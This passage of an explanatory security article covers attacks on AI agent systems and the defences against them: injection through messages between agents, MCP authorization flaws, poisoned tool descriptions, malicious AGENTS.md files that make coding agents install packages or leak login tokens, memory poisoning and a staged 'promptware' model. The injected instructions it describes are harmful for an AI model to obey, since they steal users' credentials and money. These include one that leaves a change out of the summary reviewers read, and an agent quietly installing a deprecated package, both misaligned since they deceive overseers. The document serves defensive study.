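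In this system, attacks through messages between agents were therefore less reliable than attacks through outside content. The paper still rates cascading attacks as the most damaging when they succeed, because one compromised agent can make the whole system fail.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with A2A and Google's ADK, in which a root agent coordinated several subagents. The attacker tried to make them reveal sensitive information. A single prompt failed in all five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five.

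With so few runs, it is unclear whether repetition weakened the agents' resistance or simply gave the attacker more chances. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, five single attempts would all fail about 73 percent of the time (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73), while at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.60). Either way, a company should limit how often a caller can retry. A2A recommends rate limits but doesn't require them.

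In another test, three agents shared a group chat. One revealed a secret once, but the other two did not repeat it. Even when an injection has worked on one agent, the others don't always pass on what they read.

In some attacks, an injected instruction has to work only once. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes one in which the instruction makes an agent install a program that contacts the attacker. The remaining steps run through that program, so they would bypass a filter on messages between agents.

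### Signed cards and lists of permitted agents

A valid signature on a card proves that the holder of a particular key approved its exact contents. The card's description may still contain a prompt injection, and the operator can change how the agent behaves without changing the card. A signature would not have exposed the malicious research assistant if the attacker operated it.

A list of permitted agents records which agents the company has decided to work with. HumanAssisted's add-on offers three policies. "Open" accepts every agent, "verified" requires the card to declare the add-on's own extension, and "strict" accepts only signers whose keys are on a local list of trusted keys. The default is "verified", but the manufacturer should choose "strict" for payments. An attacker can register an agent under a name similar to a permitted agent's, so the list should identify agents by their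 keys.

A list of approved agents could have kept the financial assistant from contacting an unknown research assistant. It would not have helped in the Bedrock study or Google's repository, where every agent was supposed to be there. Someone also has to maintain the list, because A2A has no standard registry of agents.

### Fixed message formats instead of free text

Checking a message against a fixed format shows only that it has the right fields and that each contains an allowed type of value. The check still leaves little room for an injected instruction. If the only permitted field is an invoice number containing only digits, the supplier can't get a sentence into the payment agent's prompt.

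This would also make the false account number harmless. The ledger agent would send "2058", and the payment agent's software would look up the amount and the supplier's account in the company's records. The ledger agent could still approve an invoice it should have rejected or book the wrong amount, so the software should also compare the amount with the purchase order. The payment agent's rights would need a small extension to let it read those records.

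The research assistant can't work this way, because a market briefing has to be free text. The company could instead have one agent read the news and give a second agent, which never receives the briefing, the tool for buying shares.

### Tokens for a single hand-off

An access token can prove that its issuer allowed a particular action. For this invoice, the token could permit one transfer of up to 8,400 euros to the account on file within the next hour. A hijacked ledger agent could not use it to pay anyone else. As with the intersection rule in the ServiceNow section, a hand-off should never give the receiving agent extra rights.

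It also matters who issues the token. If the ledger agent can issue its own tokens, an attacker who hijacks the agent can get one for a false payment. If the accounting system instead issues a token only after matching the invoice to the purchase order and the supplier's record, the token is also evidence of that check.

Such a token doesn't replace a check on the sender. In one example, Certified uses a certificate to identify the calling agent and a separate token for that agent's permissions.

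Sending tokens inside messages exposes them to every agent in the chain. A2A recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that requested it, over a secure channel. If a credential has to pass through other agents, only the agent that requested it should be able to use it.

### Confirmation outside the chat

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence against session smuggling, as long as the model can't influence how the approval request appears. The request could appear in a fixed part of the application or as a notification on the user's phone. In the second demonstration, a user who had asked for news would have seen a request to approve buying ten shares.

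A2A lets a remote agent pause a task when it needs authorization. Ghumare notes that pausing does not authorize anything, and that approval given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The client may pass the authorization request to another agent or service, and A2A doesn't require a person to make the final decision. A company that wants a person to decide has to enforce that requirement in its own software.

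An approval proves only that someone with a particular login accepted what the screen showed.

### Logs that link each action to its origin

A log can show which document led to a transfer, but it can't stop the transfer. Ghumare recommends recording A2A's task and context IDs from the start. The receiving agent creates a new ID for each task, so an invoice that passes through three agents can have three task IDs. The manufacturer's software has to store these IDs with the messages and the original scan so an investigator can trace a payment back to its invoice.

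The software around the agents should write the log, because a hijacked model could leave out steps. A2A's rules prohibit logging credentials or personal data unless they are necessary and properly protected. An investigator needs the bank details to trace a false payment, so the manufacturer should keep them in the log and restrict who can read it.

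## The Model Context Protocol: deciding which agent may use which tool

A2A connects agents to each other. To read a file or record an invoice, an agent needs a tool, which it usually connects to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP's software development kits have more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

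### From a request to a result

In an MCP connection, the client is the part of an AI application that manages the connection, and the server offers the tools. Suppose the manufacturer keeps its purchase orders in a cloud file store with an MCP server, and a clerk asks a desktop assistant for order 2058.

1. The assistant's client fetches the list of tools from the server, and the assistant adds it to the model's prompt.
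2. The model produces a tool call to read the file for order 2058.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the function and returns the text of the order, which the model uses to answer the clerk.

None of these steps checks whether the clerk may read the order. MCP has rules for such a check, but they are optional. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55 percent of which offered their tools without a login. Most of the open servers it examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that included phone numbers and home or business addresses.

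### How the assistant gets a token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies the OAuth standard to remote servers. It separates the MCP server, which accepts access tokens, from the authorization server, which logs users in and issues the tokens. The two may belong to different organisations. If the file store requires a token, the assistant gets one as follows.

1. The client sends its request without a token. The file store refuses it and replies with the address of a file that names its authorization server. The client fetches that server's description and records its name, known as the issuer.
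2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. An administrator may have registered it in advance. Otherwise, it can give the web address of a client metadata document, a public file with the application's name and the addresses that may receive login replies. The fallback is open registration (formally Dynamic Client Registration), in which any program can sign itself up and receive an ID.
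3. The client opens the authorization server's login page in the clerk's browser. Its request names the file store and lists the permissions it wants, called scopes. It also includes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of a random secret that the client keeps. The clerk logs in and approves, and the browser returns to the client with a one-time code.
4. The client checks who issued the code, then sends it to the authorization server with the secret. It receives an access token for the file store. Someone who copied the code on its way through the browser could not use it without the secret. This safeguard has the name PKCE.
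5. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the file store has to check that the token is valid, that it is meant for this file store and that it covers the action.

The clerk's approval in step 3 is the only decision a person makes. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) follows a similar request for a board presentation and notes that the agent may act on a single approval hundreds of calls later.

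### Why a server must not pass a token on

The file store may depend on another service, such as a search engine run by a different company. The easiest way to program this is to forward the clerk's token to the search engine, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits that. The file store has to log in to the search engine as a client itself, using a separate token.

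If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use the tokens found there to access all the others. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding tokens undermines limits and logs. An assistant could bypass the file store's cap on requests by sending its token straight to the search engine. The search engine's log might also show the file store's requests as coming from someone else.

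The search engine might also treat the token as already checked by the file store. If the file store had not checked it, an attacker with a token stolen from an unrelated service could use the file store as a confused deputy.

Even with separate tokens, a break-in at the file store is dangerous, because the store's own token for the search engine may cover every customer's files. That token needs at least as much protection as the clerk's.

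### How the rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect tools on a single computer, and its first version did not require a login for remote servers. The table's earlier rows follow the history in Zhou and colleagues, and the last row follows the official MCP changelog, *Key Changes* (2026).

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
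| 26 March 2025 | OAuth with PKCE for remote logins; open client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers publish which authorization server they use; each token is for one server, which must check this |
| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred; open registration kept as a fallback |
| 28 July 2026 | No protocol sessions; tool names in request headers; check on who issued an authorization code; client credentials bound to their issuer; open registration deprecated |

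"Deprecated" means that open registration still works but new software should not adopt it. MCP's policy leaves at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) points out that none of the July authorization changes is a new idea, since companies have long dealt with the same questions in ordinary login systems. They matter more in MCP because one client may use many servers, each with a different authorization server.

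### The mix-up that the issuer check prevents

Suppose the clerk's assistant already uses the company's accounting server, and the clerk adds an exchange-rate tool without knowing that the tool's authorization server belongs to an attacker.

1. The client records the exchange-rate login as the issuer and sends the clerk's browser there.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the genuine accounting login, with a request for access to the accounting system in the assistant's name.
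3. The clerk sees a genuine page and approves. The accounting login issues a code, which the browser delivers to the assistant.
4. According to the client's record, this login belongs to the exchange-rate tool. The client therefore sends the code and the PKCE secret to the attacker, who exchanges them at the accounting login for a token.

PKCE doesn't help because the client itself hands over the secret. Naming the intended server in the request doesn't help either, because the attacker can rewrite the request in step 2.

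Under the July rules, the accounting login should add its own name to the reply, and the client must compare that name with its record before sending the code anywhere:

```
Issuer recorded before login    exchange-rate login
Issuer named in the reply       accounting login
Result                          no match, so the client discards the code
```

The check works only if the honest authorization server includes its name, which the July version recommends but does not require. If the server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

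The client also has to record the right issuer in the first place. A flaw in MCP's official Python development kit shows what can happen when it doesn't. According to *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026), a malicious MCP server could supply login details that named the user's real authorization server but gave an attacker's address for exchanging codes. Both names in the comparison above would then match, but the client would send the code to the attacker.

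The client also sent its own long-lived secret. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test and obtained a working token. The fixed versions, released on 7 September, determine the expected authorization server before fetching any details.

Agents that log in without a person present, as the agents in the invoice workflow do, need more than the update. The developer also has to name the expected authorization server in the code. One of the two fixed versions gives a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

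### Open registration and account takeover through one link

Open registration lets an assistant connect to a service whose operator doesn't know it, but an attacker's application can register just as easily. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* describes how Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, used open registration at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. The findings date from 1 December 2026. The three companies serve hundreds of millions of users and asked Salt not to name them.

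Registering an application does not by itself give an attacker access to anyone's account, so Salt Labs combined it with a second flaw at each service. These flaws included a faulty check on reply addresses, which could send login codes to the attacker's server, and a consent form that the attacker's website could submit. Another service treated a user's earlier approval of an official AI integration as approval of the attacker's application.

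Once a logged-in user clicked a single link, the attacker could use the service's MCP connection with that user's access, which might include business files, advertising tools and some payment functions.

Model Context Protocol guidance describes how an attacker can exploit a user's earlier approval. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect to an existing service using one client ID for all their users. When a clerk first approves the proxy, the service stores a cookie in the clerk's browser. An attacker then registers an application with the proxy, gives a redirect address on the attacker's own site and sends the clerk a link. When the clerk opens it, the service recognises the cookie and the proxy's client ID, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends its own authorization code to the attacker.

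The guidance requires such a proxy to ask for consent separately for each application before contacting the service behind the proxy. The consent page must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect URI. The proxy must also match redirect URIs exactly, without wildcards.

Salt's announcement mentioned no attacks on real users, and outsiders can't check its findings because the companies are unnamed, but other work makes them plausible. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports several one-click takeovers of the same kind at well-known organisations and attributes them to the proxy design. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found at least one authentication flaw in each; 96.6 percent had flaws in open registration. They could test only servers that offered open registration, so this isn't the rate for MCP servers in general. The study also predates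 the July version.

Client metadata documents improve on open registration because they tie an application to a web domain, so a service can choose to accept only applications from known domains. If it accepts any domain, an attacker can publish a document too, and a faulty consent page would be as dangerous as with open registration.

Desktop applications are vulnerable even with a list of known domains, because they usually receive login codes at an address on the user's own computer. A malicious program on that computer could present the real assistant's document and wait for the code at such an address, while the clerk would see the real assistant's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must therefore show where the code will be sent, though a clerk may not know what a local address means.

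### Letting the company's sign-on system decide

With consent pages, each employee has to judge each server alone. In a company with dozens of servers, a new employee has to click through dozens of pages, and someone has to revoke those approvals when the employee leaves. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, calls repeated consent prompts one of the biggest complaints from companies.

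Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension that became stable in June 2026, gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the sign-on system that employees already use for mail and other accounts. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the flow:

1. The clerk signs in to the assistant with a company account.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to a particular MCP server. The provider checks the administrator's rules, for example whether the clerk belongs to the accounts department.
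3. If the rules allow it, the provider returns a signed statement that identifies the clerk.
4. The assistant sends this statement to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks the signature and issues an access token. The clerk sees no consent page.

The service still controls its own tokens. Atlassian, whose implementation is in private beta, checks the company's statement and then issues a token with its own scopes.

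The signed statement may include an email address, which the service can use to find the clerk's existing account. The identity provider confirms this address, whereas in the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow an outsider supplied it. The documentation still recommends matching accounts by a permanent ID and using the email address only for accounts that existed before the company turned on the extension.

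A company that uses this flow can keep an attacker's application off its list of approved clients, so a link like Salt Labs' would not work. The company loses this protection if the service also lets employees log in through the ordinary consent page.

Under central control, an administrator's mistake can affect more people. If a rule gives the whole accounts department access to the wrong server, nobody sees a consent page that might lead them to question it. According to the documentation, revoking access takes effect immediately, but the identity provider plays no part when a client uses a token it already holds. Unless the service cancels that token, it may work until it expires. Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* notes that companies can make tokens short-lived under this system without inconveniencing anyone, because the assistant renews them in the background.

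### Who has to secure a protocol without sessions

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake, after which every request carried a session ID. This tied the client to one copy of the server unless the operator shared session records among all the copies. The maintainers emphasise that in the new version any copy can answer any request, because each request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

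A server that needs to keep data between calls creates a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can see the handle, reason about it and use it with other tools. They also tightened the rule on questions to the user, so that a server may send one only while it is handling a request that the user or the agent started, which prevents unsolicited approval prompts.

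Kale (2026), who builds agent systems with MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version of MCP shifts security work from the protocol to developers and the computers where agents run. A handle is text in the conversation, so an attacker can use an injected instruction to read or replace it. Kale calls such a handle a valid credential.

A stolen handle gives an attacker access only if the server is badly written. The Model Context Protocol guidance prohibits servers from treating a handle as proof of identity and advises storing each handle with the user ID from the verified token, so that anyone who presents another user's handle gets an error. The problem is not entirely new, since attackers could also hijack the old session IDs.

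Kale is right that developers have to do the work, because MCP can specify that they should check a handle's owner but can't enforce it. The check also doesn't help if the attack runs inside the clerk's own agent. If the clerk has prepared two batches of payments, each with its own handle, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the agent add a payment to the wrong batch. The request would pass the check because it would come from the right user, with a valid token and a handle that belongs to that user.

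Kale's other main concern is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server send small interactive pages for the assistant to display. An attacker who stored a script in such a page could have it run when a colleague opened the page. The page runs in a restricted frame, and the maintainers say its actions go through the same consent and audit steps as any tool call. A company that has switched off approval for routine calls would therefore get little protection from the consent step.

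### Permissions for each tool

A valid token shows that the agent may call a tool, but not that a particular call serves the user, just as the valid signature on the ledger agent's approval did not show that the account number was right. Dissanayaka leaves it to the surrounding software to judge whether the agent should have requested the action. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article on the vendor Permit.io's site, argues that a separate policy check should decide whether each call runs.

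Narrow scopes reduce how often that question arises. The file store could have separate scopes for reading and writing, with the assistant starting on a read-only token. When the assistant first tries to save a file, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope, and the client asks the authorization server for a new token. The clerk may then see a second consent page.

The new token covers both reading and writing, because the specification advises clients to keep the scopes they already had. An assistant that needed to save one file in the morning may still have write access when it opens a hostile document in the afternoon. To avoid this, the company could give the writing tools to a separate agent that doesn't read outside documents.

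The starting permissions can also be too broad. If a server doesn't specify the required scopes for a request, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the guidance, developers should therefore keep that list short, but the manufacturer can't rely on every tool supplier to do so.

A scope often covers several tools. Permission to write files may include permission to delete them, so a company needs its own list of which agent may call what. For the invoice workflow, it could look like this:

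| Tool | Reading agent | Ledger agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the scanned invoice | Yes | No | No |
| Read purchase orders and supplier records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Book an invoice | No | Yes | No |
| Submit a transfer | No | No | With approval |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | No | No | No |

With this list, an attacker who controls the reading agent cannot book or pay anything directly. The list doesn't cover the values an agent enters, so those values still need to be compared with the purchase order.

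Read-only tools can also cause harm. As in CoSnitch, any tool that can open an address the model chooses can send data out, even if its name suggests a simple lookup. A list of permitted tools cannot stop an agent from copying text from one of them into another. Preventing that requires checks on the data itself.

### Gateways

The manufacturer could enforce its list in a gateway, a program that forwards or blocks each request from the agents. Without one, the manufacturer would have to set the same rules separately in the file store, the accounting system and the bank connection, and some of these may not support rules for individual tools.

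The July version makes a gateway simpler to build. The tool's name now appears in a request header, so the gateway can block a transfer by the ledger agent without reading the body. Servers must reject a request whose header and body name different tools. Without this rule, an attacker could label a transfer as a lookup in the header. Servers that still use an older version can't be relied on to compare the two, so a gateway in front of them has to read the body.

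A tool's name doesn't include the amount or recipient of a transfer. MCP lets the tool's developer choose parameters to be copied into headers as well. If the bank's developer has not included the amount, the gateway must read the request body to enforce a limit of, say, 10,000 euros per transfer.

A network gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. An MCP server installed on an employee's computer can exchange messages with the assistant directly, so the company also has to control what employees install.

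Some gateways act as the MCP server for the agents and contact the real servers on their behalf. The ban on passing tokens applies to these gateways, so they need a separate credential for each service behind them. An attacker who broke into such a gateway could use all of these credentials, including the one for payments.

On the real servers, every request would also appear to come from the gateway, so the gateway's log has to record which agent and user started each call. Like A2A's task and context IDs, MCP's tracing IDs help with this. They now have standard names and make it possible to trace a call from the assistant through the MCP server to the services behind it.

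## Packages, skills, instruction files and memory that agents load

A gateway can block a forbidden tool call, but it doesn't examine the code behind a permitted tool or the text that comes with it. By the time an agent starts on a task, its software may have loaded several kinds of material that outsiders wrote or influenced:

- Tool packages are the programs that run MCP servers. Companies often get them from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python).
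- Skills are folders of instructions for particular tasks. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, each has a file named SKILL.md and may include scripts and reference documents. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025.
- Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, contain guidelines for coding agents that work in a folder.
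- Memory is what the agent's software has stored from earlier sessions.

A company can make prompt injection somewhat harder by marking the text of an email as data. That doesn't work for skills and instruction files, because they are only useful if the agent follows them.

### Tool descriptions that steer the model

The security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker can steer an agent using only a tool's description, and named the attack tool poisoning. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, dates the demonstration to April 2025. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* describes a tool that looks to the user like a simple calculator. Its description contains an instruction for the agent to read the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, and pass it to the calculator as a parameter. The key then reaches whoever runs the tool.

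A tool's description enters the prompt with the rest of the tool list, so it can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool. Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent also has an exchange-rate tool, and its description falsely states that all foreign transfers must go through a certain account. The company's list of permitted tools wouldn't stop such a transfer, but checking the account against the supplier's record would.

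The tool's maker can also change a description after the company has approved it. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) calls this a rug pull.

In August 2025, the MCPTox benchmark tested 20 models with 1,312 malicious cases. The attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on several models, including 72.8 percent on OpenAI's o1-mini. Those models are now old. Workloft cites a newer study with a success rate of 22.9 percent when the agent's software had no defences. The two tests used different cases, so comparing their results doesn't show how much models have improved.

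Approval prompts help only if each approval covers one action. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test that the company OX Security ran using Claude Code with the older Haiku 3.5 model. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then got a sensitive file without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour.

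### Coding agents that install abandoned servers

Coding agents often install MCP servers themselves, so when a developer asks for a connection to GitHub, the agent has to pick a package. In November 2026, Glow Labs reported that agents sometimes pick packages that nobody maintains. In an example from Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server, whose archived repository carries a notice that it will get no security updates, instead of GitHub's own server.

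Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98 percent of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2 percent, the user had asked for the old package by name. The 98 percent figure could be the same whether 50 or 5,000 out of every 10,000 sessions involved a deprecated server, so it indicates where the bad choices come from but not how common they are.

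Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start any other program on the computer instead of the browser, and the developer's permission for web browsing covers this too. The maintainers rejected the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Nobody has seen an attacker use the flaw.

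The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, so deprecating them hasn't stopped their use. The download count is a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because one automated system can download a package many times.

Ordinary security tools are likely to miss these servers because the servers don't appear in a project's list of dependencies and their flaws have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match. A warning may not help either. In one session, the agent saw a notice on npm that the package was deprecated and installed it without telling the user.

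### A pinned server whose code kept changing

A company that chooses a maintained server can pin it by naming the exact release to run, but James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that the code may still change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that a server pinned to one release on an administrator's computer ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including those for cryptography and for handling login tokens.

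The cause was uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. Developers usually state a range of acceptable versions for each dependency. Many also supply a lock file, which Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* describes as a list of the exact version of every package. Some lock files include a hash of each package as well, so the installer can reject a file that someone has altered. This server's project had a lock file with hashes, but uvx installed from the ranges. With invented version numbers, the situation looked like this:

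```
Configuration    server 1.4.2                 same release every time
Ranges           crypto library 3.0 or later  newest version at each rebuild
Lock file        crypto library 3.0.7 + hash  not used
```

In a single week, the servers on this computer connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Malicious code in any of their dependencies would have had the same access. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which copies itself from package to package, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

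Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either every time the server launched or every time it was installed or rebuilt. The sample was not random, but a cautious company would probably start with servers from a vendor's catalogue.

### Injected instructions compared with malicious code

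Scanners for software packages mostly look for malicious code. OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and found that hostile text was more common than code that runs at installation in some of the material agents load. Infosecurity Magazine gives these shares:

| Flagged components | Injected instructions | Code that runs on installation or import |
|---|---|---|
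| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Agent skills | 26% | 0% |

The zero for skills partly reflects the format, since copying a folder of text doesn't run any code. A script inside the folder can still do harm if the agent later runs it. OX Security also found that 44 percent of the skills contained instructions to send data out. Agents usually already have permission to do this, so an attacker doesn't need a malicious program.

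These are shares of the components that OX Security had already flagged as suspicious, so a company can't use them to estimate the risk of the next skill it installs. A February 2026 audit by Snyk, cited in Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or about 2 percent. Both OX Security and Snyk sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

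Hostile text is also harder to investigate afterwards. According to Noma Security's analysis in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), a company can log the inputs and outputs of an MCP tool. For a skill, the log shows the load time and perhaps that the agent later deleted a file, but linking the deletion to a sentence in the skill takes guesswork.

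### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes a case that Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. The company's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. Its researchers traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

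Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that when the researchers opened Codex in a folder with this file and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Codex refused a short request to install the package, but the file disguised the order as part of 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines.

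Codex uses these settings in all projects on the machine, so the attacker's command runs again each time the user starts a new session. Deleting the AGENTS.md file doesn't undo the changes.

The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. The file said a settings change would route requests through the company's internal gateway, but the change sent them to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers copied and used to take over the account.

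Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in an untrusted folder, but it treats the Downloads folder as trusted if the user has worked there before. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever Security doubts that prompts to trust a folder protect anyone. He says a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts the prompt. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, although one security company's customers may not be typical.

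A dependency can plant the same kind of file. NVIDIA describes a compromised library that checks whether it is running under Codex and, if so, writes an AGENTS.md. The file contains instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of the summary that reviewers read. OpenAI concluded that this adds little to the risk of a compromised library, which can already do harm directly. The attacker does gain little extra access, but the agent makes the harmful change under the developer's name and omits it from the summary, so a reviewer who relies on the summary is less likely to catch it.

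### Memory that outlasts the attack

Many agents store facts and preferences between sessions. *MemoryDojo* gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent whose software stores the statement as a preference may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

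In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an instruction lasts. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through series of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each task ran in a new session, with only the agent's memory carried over. The team added a hostile instruction to one tool result in the first session and counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They ran the test with five memory systems, and in a second round they used wording that another model had refined through trial and error.

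| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original wording | Later tasks affected, refined wording | Series affected at least once, refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but retrieved it less often than the others did, so retrieval can matter more than storage. Graphiti searches for facts about how things are related, and in a run the team inspected, those facts did not include the instruction.

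The agents in this test began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the team first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the four kinds of task, the instruction affected between 0 and 5.3 percent of later tasks. With Memora, it still took effect at least once in 45 percent of the series. Even an instruction that rarely works would have many opportunities to take effect in a ledger agent that books hundreds of invoices a week.

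Poisoned memories can also multiply, because when an agent acts on one, its software may save a record of that session, including the instruction. With A-MEM and the refined wording, 63 percent of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original entry would not have removed the instruction from memory.

Whether an agent stores a false memory depends heavily on its model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false statements about the user in documents. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 percent of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence its actions.

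### Promptware: attacks in several stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attacks like these resemble malware more than SQL injection. They call them promptware and divide them into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the injection enters the prompt.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model list the tools and data it can reach.
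4. Persistence: the instructions survive the session.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, moves money or runs code.

An attack can skip stages. Of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, at least 21 included four or more stages, and none included more than five. None of the three from 2023 included as many as four. This suggests that attacks may be using more stages over time, but the sample is a selection of prominent cases, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to try something more elaborate each year.

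At the persistence stage, a malicious email in a mailbox becomes active again only if a search retrieves it, as in EchoLeak, while an entry in memory that the software adds to every prompt is active in all later sessions. The settings change in the Codex case is more durable still, because the attacker's command runs at start-up regardless of the model's output, and a better injection filter would not remove it.

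The scheme is useful in practice because a company can stop an attack after its first stage has succeeded. Brodt and colleagues compare defences by the burden of installing, using and maintaining them. For example, regularly resetting an agent's memory limits how long an infection lasts, but it also erases information the agent needs for its work.

### An internal registry

An internal registry is a company's own list of the servers and skills its agents may install. In Salesforce's Agentforce, administrators similarly decide which MCP servers and tools are available, according to AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*. Glow Labs recommends approving one server for each service and checking whether npm lists it as deprecated. The agent would then find GitHub's own server on the list and would be unable to install an unlisted package named in its training data.

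This works only if the company also blocks installations from public registries. Otherwise the agent can still fetch the old package by name.

The list needs regular checks, because a safe entry can become unsafe even if the entry doesn't change. In the public registries that OX Security studied, more than 2 percent of 5,095 server addresses no longer worked, and some of those were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there.

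Reviewing each update takes the most work. Docker uses Claude Code and Codex to examine every proposed change to the servers in its catalogue, and people make the final decision. The reviewing agents read untrusted code, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in a code comment. The agents should therefore have no credentials worth stealing and no power to approve a change.

### Freezing and patching

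Corelight tested whether a company can keep a server's code from changing. It pinned five servers to exact source code versions, installed each once from a lock file with hashes, started them directly instead of through a launcher, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and each server's package list matched its installation-day list every time.

Freezing a server also leaves its existing flaws in place. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. A company that never updates avoids hijacked releases but stays exposed to every flaw that becomes public after the freeze.

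Hijacked releases are often available for only minutes or hours, so a server that always installs the newest version immediately takes a risk that waiting even a day would often avoid. But a known flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays. It is therefore sensible to freeze the code and change it only for a reason, such as fixing a known flaw. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates the affected ones the next morning. This is a lot of work for a small company, which is a reason to run fewer servers.

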